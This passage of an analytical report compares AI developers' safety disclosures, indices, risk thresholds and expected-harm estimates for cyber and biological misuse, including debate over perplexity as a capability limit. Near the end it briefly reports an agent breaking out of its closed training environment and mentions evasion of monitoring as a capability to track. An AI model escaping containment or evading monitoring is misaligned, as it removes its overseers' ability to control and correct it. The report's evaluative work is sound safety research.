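For cars, Teoh and colleagues want companies to report mileage by month, location and whether a human was supervising. They also want one record per crash, using the injury scale that police already use. The equivalent for language models would be the number of conversations by month, model version and kind of use, along with an agreed definition of a harmful event and the judge's error rates. Companies could publish these totals without releasing any conversations. The earlier comparison of A and B needed only four numbers from each company, the counts of harms and chats for each of two kinds of use.

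The number of harms would be much harder to obtain than the others. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a police report, and the company's sensors record it. If someone follows bad medical advice at home, the developer's logs may end before the harm occurs. A company that follows up with its users, or works with hospitals to trace what happened, will find more harms than one that does neither, so it will look less safe unless both have to search equally hard.

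## Comparing companies from what they publish

Anyone can read a developer's publications, but few outsiders can see its logs. Developers release most leading models with a system card (also called a model report), which describes the tests they ran before release. Many also publish a safety policy on how they will handle dangerous capabilities, and some answer questionnaires from outside groups. To compare companies, reviewers write a checklist, search each company's documents for every item, and mark it present, partly present or absent.

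This method measures what companies disclose and promise. Unless the documents include test results, it does not measure how the companies' systems behave. A company that tests carefully but publishes little will score below one that tests badly but describes its tests in full, because reviewers cannot tell whether a company skipped a test or did not report it.

### Three reports on chemical and biological tests

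*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reviews three system cards from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These cards were among the most detailed of the time. The review covers only benchmarks related to chemical and biological weapons, and uses STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria in six groups.

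| Group | What a report should contain, for example |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger in question, the score that would signal it, a sample question |
| Test and scoring | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in place, the prompts and tools |
| Model's results | An average or maximum, the uncertainty, the number of runs |
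| Baseline | Human scores and how the testers obtained them, or another comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, and the results that would have overturned it |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 apply to any one benchmark. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a benchmark on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for one with long-form questions. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google's was 5 of 19. Combining the best practice from all three companies would at least partly meet 16 of the 23 criteria. No company met the other seven. None gave a sample question, described its elicitation in full or specified which results would have changed its conclusion about risk.

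Omissions can make a comparison impossible even when companies use the same test. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory work. Only Google gave confidence intervals, so a reader could not check whether chance explained a gap between Gemini and either rival's models. Google left out human scores, which OpenAI and Anthropic both gave.

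The version of the test also matters. OpenAI used one in which each question has a single correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must select every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which version it used, but a reader who did not know about the harder one could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

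Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was close to them on the other three. This comparison is imperfect, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did.

Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons. The report gave no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the test measured recall of facts or the ability to plan. With so few questions, a score of 20 out of 33 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 44–75%.

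Companies may have good reasons to leave things out. A sample question could help an attacker, and details of elicitation could help a competitor. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the sensitive parts removed, and showing the full elicitation method to a third party who can vouch for it publicly. STREAM gives credit for details withheld on security grounds if a third party has publicly vouched for them.

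The review is small, the reports it covers are now old, and the reviewers helped write the checklist they applied. They think reporting has generally become more detailed over time. The counts also do not show which of the three models was most dangerous.

### Results before and after safeguards

STREAM asks companies to state which safeguards were active during a test. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) asks for results both with and without safeguards. Results without them indicate what the model could do for someone who bypasses the safeguards or steals the model's weights, and results with them show whether the safeguards work.

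Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI found that OpenAI had published results for o1 both with and without safeguards. For Claude 3.5, Anthropic had published only results without safeguards, and for Gemini 1.5, Google had published only results with them, so readers could not compare these two models from the companies' own reports.

FAR.AI then tested four models itself. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it instead used chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. It also rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and measured how often each model complied.

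| Model | Accuracy on mild questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

Comparing these models' safety requires both their compliance rates and their accuracy. The last three models complied about equally often, but o1 knew the most chemistry of the three, so it would probably have been the most useful to an attacker who got past its safeguards. GPT-4o was about as accurate as o1 but complied far more often.

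Bowen and colleagues sorted the models into groups using thresholds of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, which they call arbitrary and use only as an illustration. Any compliance threshold between 15% and 50% would produce the same groups, but lowering the accuracy threshold to 50% would move Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the high-capability group with o1. The models are long out of date, so the study is now useful mainly for its method.

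### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades whole companies. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It has published four editions of the index since November 2024, the latest in July 2026, and its home page listed no newer one in early December.

The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Staff at the institute gathered evidence up to 3 June from public documents, benchmark results, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies by domain, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

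| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
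| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

("Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.)

The gap between the top three companies and the rest is wide, but some of the smaller differences mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and could have received one if a single expert had graded it a full letter higher in one domain. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are 0.01 points apart. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how much the experts disagreed.

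Changes between editions are also hard to interpret. Since December 2025, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. But the institute added an expert panelist and two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, and these changes may account for some of the movement.

### Objections to the index

One objection is that the weights are subjective. The Future of Life Institute replies that discretion lets experts emphasise what they consider most critical, and that the experts grade against absolute standards. It accepts that this discretion conflicts with full consistency between experts.

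SaferAI, another nonprofit, uses fixed weights instead. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety policies on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Fixed weights are still a matter of judgement, but SaferAI published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with a weight can change it and recalculate the result.

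The index also rewards disclosure. This is deliberate in the information-sharing domain, where one of the ten indicators is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. In the other domains, the institute admits that it can rarely distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little about its practices. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. It tries to limit the problem of missing evidence by choosing indicators for which useful evidence exists, using the survey to fill gaps, and giving the experts a guide to Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies make fewer voluntary pledges. The experts still treated missing evidence differently from one another. When grading governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there.

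The overall grade mixes policy with performance, which is the biggest problem for anyone comparing AI systems. Only four of the 37 indicators are scores on safety benchmarks. All four are in the current-harms domain, which has nine indicators and makes up a sixth of the overall grade. If the experts weighted those nine equally, benchmark scores would determine about 7% of a company's overall grade (4/9 × 1/6). Meta therefore ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall, even though both did better on current harms. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) likewise warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

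The institute publishes the domain grades separately, so readers can look at the grade for current harms on its own. That domain also covers privacy, watermarking and military contracts, so it too measures more than performance. The institute describes benchmark results as a minimum rather than a full picture of harm, and plans to cover more kinds of harm.

Some indicators also reflect contested policy views. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A reader who opposes such a ban would not mark a company down for refusing to sign.

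### Same heading, different commitments

A checklist of policies can also make companies look more alike than they are. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records which of nine elements appear in 12 companies' policies. All 12 policies cover accountability, nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all nine elements, so a reviewer who only counted elements would rank those six companies equal.

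The commitments under each heading vary considerably. All 12 companies promise safeguards on the models they release, but against different dangers. Meta's policy covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation, automated AI research and misaligned models. Cohere concentrates on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. Even companies that set a threshold for the same danger, such as biological weapons, may define it differently.

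Accountability varies just as much. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 companies a zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. They also found that companies often use phrases such as "may consider" when describing major steps like pausing development.

A company can weaken a commitment while its policy still covers the same topic. METR listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies with conditions for halting development. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute reported that all four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. A reviewer who checked only whether a policy mentioned halting could give it the same score before and after such a change.

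California's SB 53 may encourage vague wording in safety policies. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own policy, and a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. Reviewers can counter this by recording what triggers each commitment, what the company must then do, who decides, and whether anyone can waive it.

### What a comparable report must contain

An outsider can compare two companies' test results only if both reports explain in enough detail what each company measured. Most of the facts below are on STREAM's checklist, and OpenAI's advice to evaluators covers several of them. The others address problems with comparing refusal rates or relying on automated judges.

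- The exact model version and the safeguards in place, with results both with and without those safeguards.
- The name and version of the test, the number of items of each type, the score on each type, and a sample item.
- The harness, tools and budget, the number of tries per item, and how the tester combined them.
- The judge, the cut-off, and the judge's error rates for that system when checked against human labels.
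- The number of failures and runs, with a confidence interval.
- The share of harmless requests blocked, if the test measures refusals.
- A baseline from human experts or a named model, tested under the same conditions.
- The result that would have changed the company's conclusion, stated before the test.

A company that cannot safely publish one of these facts can ask an independent reviewer to check it and publish a statement. Some of these facts would take almost no effort to include. In the report's first example, separate rates for plain and disguised requests would have been enough to show that assistant B was safer than A.

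## Comparing risks across domains by expected harm

Readers would need more than the facts on that list to rank two different kinds of danger. Suppose an assistant responds unsafely to 5% of requests for help with cyberattacks and to 5% of medical questions. Which problem is worse also depends on how often people make each kind of request and what happens after an unsafe response.

If the assistant receives 10,000 of the cyber requests and 1 million of the medical questions a year, it gives 500 unsafe cyber responses and 50,000 unsafe medical ones. If one in 100 of the unsafe cyber responses leads to a successful attack costing $200,000, the total loss is $1 million. If one in 1,000 of the unsafe medical responses leads to an injury costing $10,000, the total is $500,000. The cyber responses then do twice as much harm as the medical ones, though there are a hundredth as many. But if the average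 attack cost $50,000, the cyber responses would do half as much harm as the medical ones.

The quantity calculated here is expected harm:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

For accidents, an "attempt" is any occasion on which harm could occur. An analyst can estimate the harm AI adds by subtracting the harm that would have happened without it. If four in five of the attackers would have succeeded with other tools, the assistant added only $200,000 of the $1 million. For medical advice, the difference could be negative, because some users would otherwise have had worse advice or none.

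### From company thresholds to annual harm

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to compare three companies' risk thresholds. The companies word their thresholds for cyberattacks very differently.

| Policy | Cyber threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
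| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | The model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The model helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | None (an earlier version described the danger but put off setting a threshold) |

Companies revise these policies often, so the table applies only to the versions listed. Anthropic's policy, for instance, had gone from version 3.0 to 3.2 by April 2026.

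The differences had practical effects that April. GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 2 of 10 tries. OpenAI classified the model as High and introduced safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 tries, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold that would require precautions, though the company could still choose to take them.

To put such models on a common scale, Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add each year if anyone could use it through a public API, the interface that lets outside software call a model. They start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world $500 billion a year, and divide this among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, the figure without AI is

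50,000 attempts × 0.50 × $4 million = $100 billion

They assume that AI adds 10% more attempts, and they take the success rate of those extra attempts from Mythos Preview's 6 out of 10:

5,000 attempts × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

This counts only the extra attempts. If AI also raised existing attackers' success rate from 50% to 60%, it would add another $20 billion.

The ten kinds of attack total $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues then multiply the harm by a factor for the type of release, with public API access set at 1.

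| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through an API with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff only | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

Some multipliers are ranges because they depend on the attacker. Vetting would exclude most petty criminals, but a government's hackers could pose as legitimate customers.

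The researchers compare these totals with $1 billion, the damage threshold in California's SB 53 definition of a catastrophic risk. To bring the total below that threshold, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is loose, because the law counts damage from a single incident, while their total consists mostly of many small crimes over a year.

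### How far the result depends on guesses

The $500 billion and the success rate for attacks on large companies are based on measurements. The $500 billion comes from surveys of crime victims in Britain and the United States, scaled up to the whole world, and from spending on cybersecurity. Its 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The researchers chose the other inputs themselves, including the division among ten kinds of attack, the number of attempts AI adds, the other success rates and the release multipliers. They call these values illustrative and want to replace them with data from audits and incidents.

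The table shows how changing one input affects the $67.9 billion figure for public access. The last row follows from the formula, and the others are the researchers' own checks.

| Change | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $1 trillion | $135.8 billion |
| The model never completes the simulated attack | $49.9 billion |
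| Defensive AI prevents half the added harm from phishing, fraud and other common attacks | $43.1 billion |
| Defensive AI prevents all of that harm | $18.3 billion |
| AI adds a tenth as many attempts as assumed | $6.8 billion |

The estimate in the third row barely separates a model that can carry out the whole attack from one that cannot. A model that failed every try on the simulated network would still receive an estimate of $49.9 billion, because 73% of the total comes from common attacks such as phishing, and no test of the model affects those inputs. The tested model's measured skill accounts for only $18 billion, and with ten tries, the 95% interval for that part runs from about $8 billion to $26 billion.

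Anterola and colleagues are most confident that the expected harm from public access exceeds $1 billion, since this holds for any baseline between $100 billion and $1 trillion. But the finding also depends on how many attempts AI adds, which they did not measure. With the $100 billion baseline, the total would fall below $1 billion if AI added a fourteenth as many attempts as they assume, which for phishing means an increase of about 1.5% instead of 20%. The result for vetted customers is even more fragile, because the total would rise above $1 billion if the multipliers were a little over three times as high.

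For these reasons, the researchers do not base their proposed minimum standard on dollar figures. The standard would require every company to strengthen its safeguards once a model's completion rate on the simulated attack, within a budget of 100 million tokens, is distinguishable from zero. To keep one lucky run from triggering the rule, they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. However, with the type of interval they chose (Clopper–Pearson), a single success is enough to meet that requirement. A model that succeeds 2% of the time would trigger the rule in 18% of ten-run tests and 87% of hundred-run tests. Fixing the number of runs in advance, as the researchers recommend, is therefore essential.

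### Why there is no biological figure

Anterola and colleagues do not estimate expected harm for biological weapons, because none of the three terms in the formula is based on observation. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that the annual number is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often they succeed, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate these quantities, but they have no record of attacks to check their estimates against.

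The researchers instead describe an attack as six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. If planning succeeds half the time and the other stages together succeed once in 1,000 attempts, perfect advice on planning could at most double the overall chance, from 0.05% to 0.1%. Help with the physical stages could raise it much further. Most existing tests measure planning and laboratory knowledge, so a high score may be weak evidence about the stages that matter most. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the whole process. Experts' protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4's help and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5's, just short of the 2.0 that Anthropic had set as a signal. But the samples were small, Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, and outsiders cannot repeat the trials.

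For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues use the speed of progress instead of harm. Anthropic's threshold is progress at double the normal rate, which they take to mean over a year, while OpenAI's is five times the 2024 rate for several months. If "several" means three, both thresholds amount to 12 months of extra progress, since (2 − 1) × 12 and (5 − 1) × 3 both equal 12. The proposed common minimum is five times the normal rate for at least three months. Progress at Anthropic up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times the earlier trend. That is slower than the common minimum but faster than the doubling in Anthropic's threshold, although the figure covers only 134 days and does not show that AI caused the acceleration. Because the common minimum can be looser than a company's existing policy, the proposal lets companies keep stricter thresholds.

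### What safety benchmarks can supply

Estimating expected harm requires frequencies and severities, and most benchmarks provide neither. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 relied mainly or entirely on the share of items passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those justified the levels by citing earlier research, industry standards or usage policies. The researchers also object to calling a failure rate on fixed prompts the "probability" of unsafe behaviour.

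They suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. The table does this for Claude 3 Haiku, an old model. (For violence and sexual content, the paper prints different results that do not follow from its formula.)

| Type of request | Not refused | Share of real queries | Answered per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
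| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

Violence has the highest failure rate, but sexual content produces six times as many answers. Neither the failure rate nor the number of answers measures severity, and one bad answer about self-harm could do more damage than thousands of sexual stories.

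Yu and colleagues include severity in an example about copyright. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of attempts to extract copyrighted text. Suppose such attempts make up 1% of a service's 3.6 million yearly queries, 0.2% of failures end in a lawsuit, and damages average $31,591. The expected cost is then about $14,000 a year. Only the 0.6% failure rate comes from the benchmark. If the 1% and 0.2% rates were each three times too high or too low, the estimate could be off by a factor of nine.

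Expected harm can also mislead an individual user. Yu and colleagues tested how well models respond to teenagers in scenarios involving suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time, but the estimated monthly burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol. This was because the researchers assumed that teenagers used ChatGPT about 20 times as much as Claude. GPT-5.6 Sol's burden per conversation was about 30% lower. A parent choosing an assistant needs this per-conversation figure, although a health agency deciding where to intervene first needs the total.

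### Comparing with a model already in use

Developers can avoid estimating harm altogether by showing that a new model is no more dangerous than one that society already accepts, much as robotaxi companies compare their cars with human drivers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, takes this approach in its provision on a "similarly safe or safer model". A developer can use it for a particular risk if the new model

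- raises no materially different scenarios for that risk;
- scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error;
- has no known differences in design, abilities or safeguards that would increase the risk.

The reference model must have been on the market before the code appeared or have gone through a full risk assessment, and the developer must know it well. A model that qualifies does not need an independent external evaluation for that risk. The second condition has the weakness that non-inferiority tests are meant to fix, which is that a real increase in dangerous ability can easily look like measurement error on a small benchmark.

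Some company policies instead measure a model's risk against what competitors have already released. The danger the model adds to that baseline is its marginal risk. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's policy does not go as far, but Anterola and colleagues quote its warning that the company's measures protect society effectively only if other developers provide similar protection.

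The argument for considering marginal risk is that withholding a model achieves little if attackers can get an equally useful one elsewhere. But every developer can make the same argument. If ten companies offer models equally useful to attackers, removing any one model prevents almost no attacks. Each model's marginal risk is therefore near zero, even though the ten together may cause a great deal of harm.

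Small allowances also add up, as in the biocreep described earlier. If each new model can be 5% riskier than the riskiest one already accepted, the tenth release can be 63% riskier than the original model and the twentieth 165% riskier. Companies that use each other's models as references will reach the twentieth release much sooner than a single company would. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons avoids this by measuring a model's help against a fixed reference, the tools available in 2021. The EU code slows the drift by requiring a full assessment of newer reference models, but this stops the drift only if the assessors' idea of acceptable risk does not change.

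### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a yardstick based on capability instead of harm. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training (pretraining) and before reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. For each token, the tester records the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then calculates

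loss = −(average log of those probabilities)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". The proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

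*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that one advantage of perplexity is that it has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also considers it an excellent research tool. His reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishes Anthropic's own loss curve but gives three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes these drawbacks.

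First, loss does not reflect capability gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but on Anthropic's internal capability scale GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Second, a company could evade the limit with almost no effort by changing its training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model. Third, a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of models departing from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

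Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that perplexity scores from different developers are hard to compare because they depend on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens. If one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 2.0, and another splits it into 200 with an average loss of 2.5, both have a total loss of 500. They predict the passage equally well, but their perplexities are 7.4 and 12.2. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would correct for tokenization, but every company would also have to use the same unseen text. Mowshowitz still finds perplexity useful, at first mainly for tracking one developer's progress.

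The two companies disagree less than they might seem to in the exchange. Kaplan notes that Pachocki would base the limits on loss and other measurements. Kaplan himself proposes tracking loss alongside a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The objection about reinforcement learning is convincing against a limit based on loss alone, since it draws on OpenAI's own models, but loss could still be one measure among several.

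Perplexity cannot replace expected harm because it doesn't account for safeguards or for who can use a model. But Anterola and colleagues' calculation of expected harm covers only misuse by people, so it gives a model used only by its developer's staff a risk near zero. Constantin reports that OpenAI said it temporarily stopped work on its strongest models in September because an agent had broken out of its closed training environment. A limit on capability would apply to such a model even if the company never released it.

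### The case against a single unit

Measuring all harm in a single unit requires an exchange rate between losses that people value differently. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Treating these thresholds as equivalent gives a rate of $20 million per casualty, though the legislators may not have intended one. Anterola and colleagues measure cyber harm in dollars and biological harm in casualties, partly to avoid a disputed conversion, so their method does not rank the two.

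A total also doesn't show who bears the harm. Someone who follows bad medical advice usually chose to ask for advice, while the victim of a cyberattack may never have used an AI system. A loss of $10,000 is trivial for a bank but could ruin a pensioner. Severity scales have a similar problem because demographic groups can systematically disagree about how harmful the same scenario is, as Yu and colleagues note.

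Harms differ in whether they can be undone. A bank can refund a stolen payment, but nobody can reverse a death or recall model weights once people have downloaded them. A certain loss of $1 billion and a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1 trillion have the same expected harm, although a country could recover far more easily from losing $1 billion than from losing $1 trillion.

A regulator with a limited budget has to decide which danger to tackle first, even without a single unit for measuring harm. A more transparent method is to keep the harms separate and calculate the exchange rate at which the ranking changes, like the break-even point for filters A and B. Suppose system A would cause two deaths and $10 million of losses a year, and system B one death and $30 million. Choosing B would prevent one death a year but add $20 million in losses, so B is the better choice only for someone who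 would pay more than $20 million to prevent a death.
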